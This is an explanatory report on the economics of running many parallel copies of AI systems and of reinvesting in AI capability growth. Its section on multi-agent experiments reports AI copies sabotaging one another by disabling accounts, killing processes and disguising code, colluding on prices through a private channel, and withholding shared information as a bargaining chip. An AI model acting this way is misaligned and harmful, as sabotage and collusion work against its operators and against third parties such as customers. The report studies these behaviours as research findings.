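# Returns to parallel AI labour and reinvestment in AI capability growth

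## The question and the quantities it turns on

Returns to parallel AI labour are the gains in output from running more copies of an AI system at the same time. Unlike a human worker, an AI system can be copied. A firm that wants a second good engineer has to hire one or spend years training one, but if it owns a model that can do the same job, it needs only enough computers to run a second copy.

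The larger claim about AI developers is that they could turn money into skilled labour by running more copies of one model, put some of that labour to work on a better model, sell the rest, and spend the earnings on more copies. If every step works well, each round makes the next one bigger. How far the claim holds depends on how much more work extra copies get done and how much they help in finding a better model. Ten thousand copies may get little more done than a hundred, and a better model may be hard to find however many copies are looking for it.

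### Models, copies and compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them. To train a model, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through it, adds practice tasks, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Training can take months on many thousands of chips, and the developer pays for it once per model.

Running a model, called inference, does not change its weights. The model takes an input and produces an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes a little computing power, so the cost of running a model grows with the amount of work it does. Any number of processes can use the same weights at once, and each process is called a copy, or instance. An agent is a copy that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it might open a file, change the code, run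 the program, read the error message and try again. Copies of one model begin with the same abilities and differ only in the instructions and other material they receive.

A developer needs computing power, or compute, to train models, run copies of them, and test research ideas in experiments. Chips used for one of these jobs are not available for the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the three uses separately, since a shortage of compute for any one of them could hold back progress even when the other two have plenty.

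### The chain from money to capability

The developer spends money to buy or rent chips, so the first link is the price of compute. The second is the number of copies this compute can run, which rises when engineers find ways to do the same work with fewer calculations. The third is the amount of useful work those copies do together.

The developer uses some of the agents' work for research and sells the rest to customers. In research, agents write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. If the research succeeds, the developer gets a more capable model, or an equally capable one that costs less to run, and the same chips then supply more or better labour. The developer uses customers' payments to buy more chips.

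OpenAI describes the second branch as its business plan. Friar, the company's finance chief, writes in *The work now within reach* that "revenue from growing use funds the next generation of research and infrastructure". OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds, on the demand side, that more work becomes worth doing when useful intelligence gets cheaper. OpenAI has good reason to describe the loop attractively, and neither source gives a figure for its strength.

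Economists measure the strength of such a link by its elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input changes by 1% and everything else stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues draw the chain as a set of arrows, give each arrow an elasticity, and multiply the elasticities around a loop to get its strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% more money buys 10% more copies, 10% more copies do 6% more research, and 6% more research improves the model by 3%. The elasticities are 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and their product is 0.3, so a 10% increase at the start produces a 3% increase at the end. A single elasticity near zero breaks the loop, even if the others are high. The strengths of separate loops add up in these models, so a research loop and a revenue loop might together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

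### The returns exponent

The third link, from copies to useful work, is the one that parallel labour puts in doubt. The simplest way to describe it is a power law:

output = (number of copies)^*a*

The power *a* is the returns exponent. When it is 1, returns are linear, so ten times the copies give ten times the output. The same tenfold increase gives about four times the output at 0.6 and about two and a half times at 0.4. These differences widen quickly as the number of copies grows.

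| Returns exponent | Output from 10 times the copies | From 100 times | From 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.6 | 4 times | 16 times | 63 times |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 16 times |

If each copy costs the same to run, a developer that uses ten times as many copies pays two and a half times as much per unit of output at an exponent of 0.6, and four times as much at 0.4. This may still be worthwhile for a company that badly wants a result this year instead of next year, provided that copies are cheap enough to begin with.

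In a power law, the exponent equals the elasticity, but real work may not follow a single power law at every scale. The elasticity could be near 1 for the first ten copies, while there are plenty of separate jobs to hand out, and fall towards zero by the ten-thousandth. A measurement made on a handful of agents is therefore weak evidence about a data centre full of them. The elasticity also describes only the effect of adding more of the same copies. Replacing them with faster or more capable ones may have different returns.

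### Three patterns of growth

Now let the output feed back. Write *A* for software efficiency, the amount of AI work of a given quality that one unit of compute yields, and suppose that the speed at which *A* improves depends on how high *A* already is:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*m*

Here *k* is a constant and *m* summarises all the feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from an equation of this form, whose behaviour depends on whether *m* is below, at or above 1. If *m* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the last. If *m* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *m* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and each doubling takes less time than the last.

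The time needed for a large improvement depends heavily on *m*. Suppose the first doubling takes one year in each case. With *m* at 0.5, the second doubling takes about 1.4 years, the third takes 2, and a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes 75 years. With *m* at 1, the same improvement takes 10 years. With *m* at 1.5, it takes 3.3 years, and the equation reaches infinity shortly after 3.4 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow the curve that far. Some limit that the equation leaves out would apply first, and the open question is how much improvement would come before then.

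Reaching infinity in finite time also depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in rounds, and the generation time is how long a round takes, from an AI system's work to the improved system that does the next round. Suppose a system starts at level 2 and each round adds the square of the current level. The levels are then 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on. This growth is much faster than exponential, but the level is finite after any number of rounds. If every round takes at least, say, a month, the level is also finite on every date. Ord proves more generally that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and does so fast enough.

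These patterns are easy to misread in real data. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration with all outside inputs held fixed, meaning no growth in staff or compute beyond what the loop itself supplies. But AI developers have been rapidly increasing both. Progress may therefore stay exponential, or even accelerate, because developers keep adding staff and compute, even though the loop's own feedback is well below the threshold.

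A one-off speed-up differs from a lasting acceleration. If coding agents doubled a company's pace of research and the pace then stayed there, the company would do two years' work in one. That would be a large gain, but the pace would not keep rising. For a lasting acceleration, each improvement has to speed up the next.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case between these two, a temporary acceleration they call a growth spurt. Suppose that training needs two processes, each using half of the compute, and that AI is good at improving only the second. Even if AI cut the second process's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double, because the first process would still need its half. In their other example, a piece of low-level chip code already runs at 50% of the possible efficiency, so it can only become twice as efficient. While a spurt lasts, it could look just like the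 start of a permanent acceleration. In a note about the paper, two of its economists at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, including data, training compute and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Where the argument came from

The statistician Irving John Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need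 ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good was partly answering an economic objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no need to build a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth the money. But he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, and he suggested valuing that machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world.

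The weak spot in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". A better designer also faces a harder design problem, and Good gave no reason why the designer should improve faster than the problem gets harder. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise and named it the proportionality thesis. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it as the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis is an assumption about the elasticity of one arrow, and it could be false.

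Good's intelligence explosion depended on the quality of the machine and hardly at all on the number of machines. The economist Robin Hanson considered the number in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which imagined "uploads", software that reproduces a particular person's brain. Copies of an upload need no upbringing or professional training, so their population could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and someone could pay for it. For example, if one contract lawyer were willing to be copied for modest wages, the copies might become a large fraction of all contract lawyers. Hanson also saw an early reason for diminishing returns, because a large family of copies thinks alike and may do worse in trades that prize creativity. His later article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, suggested that the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy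 millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Owners would train a few machines intensely and copy the best.

Cheap copies are enough to speed up growth greatly, even if they are no cleverer than people. In Hanson's 1998 growth model, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, investors can buy machine labour of this kind as they buy any other capital. With numbers he considered conservative, the doubling time of the world economy falls from 16 years to 18 months. If some jobs stay exclusively human, so that human labour has a 5% weight in production instead of its earlier 25%, the doubling time is 27 months. In both cases, growth speeds up once and settles at a new exponential rate. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience, the model became much more sensitive, and lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to replace steady growth with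 continual acceleration. The pattern of growth can therefore depend on a small change in one parameter, and nobody can measure the parameters very well.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that Hanson had left out the agent smarter than any human, which was Good's whole point. Yudkowsky recast the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to get better algorithms or more hardware. He treated returns on brain size, speed and population separately. In his pessimistic case, the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one would.

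Yudkowsky's illustration was the first nuclear reactor, in which every 10,000 neutrons led to 10,006 in the next generation. Its output took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same ratio, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the example does distinguish the gain per round from the time per round, which are easy to confuse.

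### What "recursive self-improvement" means

Most of this is now discussed under the name recursive self-improvement, or RSI, a term writers use with different meanings. According to METR's economists, some people use it for any feedback from AI capability to AI development, others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for fully autonomous development. The same writer can also use it in more than one sense. According to Cunningham's survey, Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote an essay in June 2026 that reserves the term for an AI system able to develop its own successor unaided, and in the same month he distinguished that "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

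A case can fit one sense of the term without fitting another. Fully automated research could still slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last, and research that still involves people could accelerate for years. Ord uses the term for all of these cases, including those in which humans still do almost all of the work and those in which the gains soon dwindle. This report does the same because that usage assumes the least. Recursive self-improvement here means AI systems contributing to the development of better AI systems, whether or not progress accelerates as a result.

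## How spending becomes AI labour

A developer pays to train a model only once, so each extra copy costs only the compute it runs on. If the price of compute is fixed, doubling that spending doubles the number of copies, all equally able. Hiring people rarely scales so evenly, because a company presumably takes the best candidates first and later hires may be less able.

The training cost per copy falls as the number of copies grows. If training a model costs $1 billion, that is $100,000 per copy for 10,000 copies and $1,000 per copy for a million. A developer can therefore justify spending far more on training one model than anyone would spend on educating one person. According to Epoch AI, a research group, developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), while one running instance needs only a few dozen.

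### Counting the copies

The number of copies a developer can run is

copies = (compute for running models × software efficiency) ÷ compute per copy

Compute per copy is the amount a copy needed at some starting date, when software efficiency was 1. Later savings appear as higher software efficiency. In an invented example, a developer has 30,000 GPUs for running models and needs 30 per copy, so it can run 1,000 copies. If its engineers then halve the calculations needed for the same work, software efficiency rises to 2 and the same GPUs can run 2,000 copies. If the developer also doubles its number of GPUs, it can run 4,000.

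Software efficiency is hard to observe directly, but prices offer indirect evidence. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill to measure the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Prices also reflect cheaper chips and sellers' profit margins, so not all of the fall comes from software. The figure also holds performance fixed, so a company that always wants the newest model will not see its bill fall nearly as fast.

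The compute in the formula should include only the share that a developer can use to run AI researchers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a developer that ran millions of copies of an AI researcher on the huge cluster that trained it, as some forecasts assume, would have nowhere to train the next model. Its extremely rough guess is that a developer will use about 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments. On that split, a developer with 100,000 GPUs that gave half of its experiment compute to AI researchers could run about 170 of them at 30 GPUs each, compared with about 3,300 if it used the whole cluster.

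### People or compute

The copies formula gives a number of workers but does not compare them with people. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, an economic model of a world in which compute can do every kind of work, makes the comparison with a single equation for each kind of work:

work done = people + compute ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute that does as much of this work as one person. It is small for work that computers do efficiently, large for work they do inefficiently, and infinite for work that no amount of compute can do. If α is 20 GPUs, then 100 people and 2,000 GPUs together do the work of 200 people, and another 2,000 GPUs bring the total to 300.

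The equation also puts a ceiling on wages. If 20 GPUs can do a person's work and each costs $2 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay that person more than $40 an hour. If the price of GPUs doubled, the ceiling would rise to $80. In this model, human work keeps a positive wage however good AI becomes, because each person's work frees some compute for other uses.

Restrepo's main result is that output eventually becomes linear in compute. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production as a possible example. While some bottleneck work still needs people, extra compute goes into other kinds of work, and each addition raises output by less than the one before. Once compute can do all of the bottleneck work, and there is enough compute to do it, extra compute can expand all of that work in the same proportion.

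So the linear relationship holds only at the end of the transition. In the version where compute is the scarce input, the value of one more unit of compute falls continuously until it settles at a constant. Restrepo also assumes that α reaches a finite value for every kind of work and that it stays the same however many copies do that work. Both assumptions are disputed.

### More copies of a better model

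A developer can use extra compute to run more copies of the same model, but could also use some of it to train a better one. Epoch AI argues that doubling compute might then more than double output. This assumes that a given model's output is proportional to the compute used to run it, and that developers can trade training compute against running compute. For example, they can train a small model for longer than usual, so that it reaches the same quality with less running compute. Or they can train less, have the model produce many answers, and use a checking process to select the best.

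Write *T* for training compute and *I* for the compute used to run the model. The trade-off says that if a developer divides *T* by some factor *x*, it can keep output the same by multiplying *I* by *x*^*c*. Now choose *x* equal to *T*, which cuts training compute to a single unit. The developer needs *I* × *T*^*c* of running compute to make up for it, and output is proportional to running compute by the first assumption. So:

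output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*

Epoch AI estimates that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much per unit of running compute. A human workforce has no close equivalent. Workers can benefit from new ideas, but an employer cannot spend more on educating one engineer and then get a million engineers with that education.

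According to Epoch AI, the trade-off usually works only over a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The argument can still hold within this limit, because a developer that doubles both kinds of compute keeps the ratio between them constant. But every product requires some minimum amount of computation, and for any task there is probably a level of training beyond which the model gets no better at it. The extra returns therefore stop after some number of doublings. They are also delayed, because the developer has to finish training the better model before it can run any copies of it.

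The assumption that output is proportional to running compute is the more doubtful one, because it sets the returns exponent on copies to 1 from the start. If the exponent is instead 0.6 and applies to the whole product *I* × *T*^*c*, with *c* at 1, doubling both kinds of compute still gives about 2.3 times the output. The exponent would have to fall to 0.5 for output to only double.

### What proportional growth assumes

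The number of copies grows in proportion to spending only if the price of compute stays constant. For the value of their work to grow in proportion as well, there have to be enough tasks of equal value, and the copies have to do the later tasks as well as the earlier ones. (Whether many copies can share one large job is a separate problem.)

Tasks are rarely of equal value, and a sensible owner starts with the most valuable, so later tasks tend to be worth less. There is a hint of this in the records of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose source code is public. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long the accepted changes of 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days included work estimated to take more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. These estimates are only an upper limit on the time saved. Without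 AI, the engineers would have built less or something different, so presumably nobody would have paid an engineer to do some of the additional work.

The quality of work can fall as a company adds identical AI copies, because the tasks differ. Epoch AI tested frontier models on tasks from its own research, and its *AI adoption and use* reports that the models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. A company that has already handed its well-defined work to AI will get less from the next thousand copies than from the first thousand.

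### When buying compute raises its price

Suppose that buying twice the compute raises the price per unit by 20%. The developer then pays 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 times as much for twice the AI labour. The exponent that relates labour to spending is log 2 ÷ log 2.4, or about 0.79. If every further doubling has the same effect on the price, ten times the money buys about 6.2 times the labour, and a hundred times the money buys about 38 times.

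This exponent multiplies the returns exponent on copies. If the work done by copies grows with an exponent of 0.6, the product is about 0.48, so ten times the money buys only about three times the work. The better-model effect raises returns. If doubling compute really did quadruple output, a developer would get that increase for 2.4 times the money.

How much the price rises depends on the buyer's share of the market. A start-up that doubles the number of GPUs it rents from a cloud company pays the listed price and has no noticeable effect on the market, but a developer that buys a fifth of the world's AI compute affects the market price. The table extends the example by assuming that the price rises 20% whenever total demand doubles, and that one buyer doubles its demand while everyone else's stays the same.

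| Buyer's share of the market | Rise in price | Cost of doubling its compute | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.01 times | nearly 1 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.1 times | 0.94 |
| The whole industry | 20% | 2.4 times | 0.79 |

But other buyers' demand changes too. If every developer plans to double its compute in the same year, the bottom row applies to all of them, including the start-up.

The memory-chip shortage of 2026 is an example of this. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and new memory factories take years to build. When all the developers order more at once, they mostly bid up the price of what existing factories can make. The 20% above is only an illustrative size for this effect, which should shrink as new factories open.

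### What a finished task costs

Even if copies of an agent are cheap, their work may not be, because failed attempts also cost money and someone has to find out which attempts failed.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how much AI a developer's own staff use. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2026) describes an earlier OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily use rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, and guesses that a better model caused the jump. The rise from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings, which roughly fits the monthly doubling that Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users use up to $23,000 of AI a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI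 agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

These amounts are what an outside customer would pay at list prices. Running the agents presumably costs OpenAI less. But if OpenAI is short of compute, any GPU time its researchers use is time it can't sell to customers, so the list price is closer to the true cost.

Whether the labour is worth $2,400 a day depends on the cost of the people it replaces. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. For a team of ten, that means six people with agents are worth as much as ten without. If output is proportional to headcount, and each of the six uses $2,400 of AI a day, the agents cost $14,400 a day and replace four people. At list prices, they pay for themselves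 if a researcher costs the company more than $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year. Some AI researchers may well cost that much, but most workers do not. The answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what a team would do.

The cost of individual tasks depends heavily on how often agents succeed. The Rundown AI gives OpenAI's estimates for October: agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Suppose that a person does the task whenever the agent fails, and write *p* for the agent's success rate. The expected cost of getting the task done is

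agent's attempt + checking + (1 − *p*) × cost of a person doing it

Trying the agent first saves money only if the attempt and the checking cost less than the agent's success rate, *p*, times the cost of a person doing the task. At $150 an hour, a three-hour task costs $450 by hand, so at a 46% success rate the attempt and the checking can cost up to $207. A six-hour task costs $900 by hand, and at a 35% success rate the limit is $315. Udinmwen reports that agents fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models, so for those tasks the limit is a quarter of a person's cost. All of these success rates are for tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the rates would probably be lower for the tasks they kept.

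The $150 an hour comes from METR (2026), which compared agents with people on total cost, including the cost of experiments. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, at a cost of very roughly $2,500. It then ran agents from a record set in March 2026 and looked for the budget at which a person would have achieved as much as the agent. This "expenditure horizon", below which the agent was better value, was between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

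The raw scores overstated the agents' progress. Two of the older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to improve, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. Even for the best models, METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the contributions. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more economical set-up would have cost much less but would not have changed the horizon much. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the dollar figures are probably out of date.

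METR's explanation for the horizon is more likely to last. It implies that running an agent twice won't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks them quickly and cheaply, but a second run has nothing left to pick, while a person can go on to the higher branches. Spending more on the same model therefore adds copies without adding much progress.

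Cheaper compute lowers the other costs of AI labour more than it lowers the cost of checking the work. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford, asked a coding agent to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), the agent gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand, and the student found several errors, including missing data.

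If an agent's attempt at the earlier three-hour task costs $40 and half an hour of a person's checking costs $75, the expected cost of getting the task done is $358, compared with $450 for a person alone. Even if compute were free, the expected cost would be $318. Unless other copies of the agent can do the checking reliably, a company that doubles its agents also has to double its human checkers, which means recruiting and training more people.

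## Why copies with shared goals might coordinate better than people

Hiring more workers brings several costs, including the cost of checking their work. Employees have their own aims, so firms pay bonuses to align those aims with the company's, pay managers to notice when they diverge, and limit access to trade secrets because anyone might leave for a competitor. If these costs grow faster than the headcount, they push the returns exponent below 1. Copies of one AI system might avoid many of these costs, which would give them a higher exponent than an equally able group of people.

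### Shulman's argument

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) developed this idea for brain emulations, the software Hanson called uploads. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Every copy of a saved emulation begins with the same motives and loyalties, so the owner needs to examine them only once. Unlike an employer vetting a job applicant, the owner can put test copies through psychological tests and staged situations, observe the software directly as it runs, and keep a version that proves trustworthy.

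Copies would become less alike as they had different experiences. Shulman's remedy is to delete each copy after a limited time and start a fresh one from the saved file. This works smoothly only if the copies accept deletion, so he defines a superorganism by its members' willingness to sacrifice themselves. He thought some people already hold views of personal identity that would let them accept deletion. They might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking.

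Deleting copies would also raise output. The owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy from that moment for each short job, and delete the copy before it got tired. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The owner could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and use the best performers as templates for the next generation.

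Shared aims would also partly replace patents and courts. If a firm spent heavily on improving an emulation and the improved copies multiplied freely, competition among them would push their wages down to the cost of running them, and the firm would recover little of its money. Copies that all wanted the group to prosper could limit their numbers without any legal threat. Shulman expected competition to favour such groups strongly, and he thought their ability to coordinate would make it easier for a single power to govern the world.

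Much of this is easier with language models than with emulations. A developer already tests one set of weights and runs it everywhere, and can end a copy by stopping a process. Because use does not change the weights, a copy drifts only through its context (the instructions, files and results it is working from), which the developer can clear at any time.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) adds that AI researchers will presumably not be tempted to leave and found a rival company. He notes that, in some growth models, the absence of this temptation would speed up technological development tremendously. A laboratory that shares all its results with human staff risks someone taking them to a rival, while one staffed by copies could share every result with every researcher without that risk.

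### Hanson's reply

Replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that coordination can bring huge gains but doubted that most of those gains require shared values, or that shared values are easy to achieve. Creatures with identical values can still coordinate badly. Values may also not be stored in a small, separate file that an owner can copy into every part of a large system. If the parts adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work.

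One objection to restarting every copy from the same saved file is that workers get better at their jobs by adapting to them. There may be no easy way to merge what many specialised copies have learned into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Frequent restarts therefore keep copies loyal but reduce specialisation and innovation.

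Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains Shulman described at little cost. An emulation could agree to the terms of its life, including when it ends, before anyone created it. He conceded that copies of one emulation, trained for the same range of tasks, could coordinate "a bit better", but he saw no reason for this to extend to much larger groups. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) listed cooperation as a possible advantage of digital minds but allowed that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now.

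Hanson's reply is strong against a single unit that covers a whole civilisation, but weaker against the more modest claim that matters for returns to AI labour, which is that copies inside one company can coordinate better than people. Ten thousand copies in a company are well within the range where he expected some benefit.

### Same weights, same goal, same information

Shulman's emulations have the same software, aims and knowledge at the moment of copying. Copies of a language model can have the same software but different aims and knowledge.

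A copy's weights determine what it can do and how it tends to behave, but its goal in a particular job comes mostly from its instructions. If a developer trains a model to serve whoever is using it, a copy working for a buyer and a copy working for a seller have opposite goals despite having the same trained tendency.

What a copy learns while working is at first only in its own context. If one copy spends three hours finding out why a program crashes, a second copy has to repeat the search unless the first writes the answer down and the second reads it.

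Trammell points out that new copies can begin with identical contexts as well as identical weights. But copies that stayed identical would mostly repeat the same work. To divide a job, someone has to give them different instructions and let them learn different things, which removes some of the sameness that was supposed to make coordination easy.

*What fully automated firms will look like* describes a more hopeful future in which models merge what they have learned and exchange internal representations instead of text, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". The agents in the 2026 experiments below had to rely on messages, forums and shared files.

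### Identical copies with conflicting tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) directly tests copies with the same weights but different goals. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 such episodes with each model and observed the copies over four hours.

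With every model, the copies soon treated one another as deliberate saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed the others' processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one copy had first locked the others out. In several episodes the Mythos 5 copies held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing copies gave up their original orders.

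The truces are good news for anyone who wants to run many agents, but identical weights cannot explain them, because the copies of Sonnet 4.6 shared the same weights with one another, just as the copies of Mythos 5 did.

Two of Anthropic's economic games show that copies can fail to cooperate when they would all gain from it, and that they can also cooperate when their owners want them to compete. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does, the copies settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same time, which ruined their scores. In a pricing game, between three and eight copies each had the goal of maximising their own profit. When given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

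### A common goal and scattered information

Anthropic also tested groups of four copies of the same model that had to choose the better of two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each also had facts of its own that, put together, favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

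Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, made cooperation as easy as they could. Ten copies of one model played for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information scattered among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. Agents could request and send pieces without limit or cost, and a sender kept what it sent. Only the agent that submitted a task earned money from it, but all ten had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted as soon as possible completed 204 tasks.

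Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks, or 79% of that number. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17%, although the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find the cause, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%. When software made every request and o3 only answered, it reached 15%. The o3 agents could do the tasks, but they did not share information. In their private notes, they often treated information as something to trade, and one note described a piece as "a great bargaining chip".

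A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, although copies with a common goal were not supposed to need such incentives. The bonus barely helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the need for it depends on the model.

Yadav and colleagues then doubled the team to 20 agents. Output per agent fell for six of the eight models but hardly changed for the simple program. The table gives some of the totals and the returns exponent each implies for this one doubling.

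| Team | Tasks with 10 agents | Tasks with 20 | Tasks per agent | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 204 | 400 | 20.4, then 20.0 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 16.1, then 14.6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 13.2, then 10.2 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 8.4, then 4.1 | about 0 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 3.4, then 3.7 | 1.09 |

The simple program shows that the work could be spread across 20 agents almost without loss. The losses came from how the models handled a larger team, with more messages to read and more requests to answer. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and DeepSeek-R1's totals varied widely between runs, so the exponents are a poor guide to current systems. But they show that shared weights, shared instructions and free communication are not enough for linear returns.

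### Forty-five agents with a forum

Anthropic's most favourable result comes from a search for security flaws in software. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a computer each and a shared forum, and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran isolated agents, each assigned to a different section of code.

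With the model Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The isolated agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. However, the isolated agents were confined to the core code, while the team could search anywhere and found about half of its flaws elsewhere. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judged the tokens used per flaw to be comparable.

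The threefold advantage is therefore weak evidence for the value of teamwork, since the team's freedom to choose where to look could explain much of it. The agents did use that freedom well, building their own tools, specialising in particular kinds of flaw, and finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The job also suits copies unusually well, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the others' work.

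### The price of sameness

Hanson's early worry that copies would think alike fits what Anthropic observed. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work on a program exactly the same name. In another, each agent could build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects also failed in similar ways, even though they could talk to each other. When agents shared a queue for computing jobs and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

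Shared errors are harder to notice than shared names, and they limit what a group gains by pooling its judgements. Let σ² be the variance of one copy's error, a measure of how far it typically strays, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two copies, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, uses the standard formula for an average over *N* agents:

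variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ *N* + ρσ²

More copies shrink the first term towards zero but leave the second untouched. *M* independent agents would have a variance of σ² ÷ *M*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent agents that the *N* copies are worth:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

As *N* grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ ρ. If ρ is 0.7, ten copies and a million copies are each worth about 1.4 independent agents.

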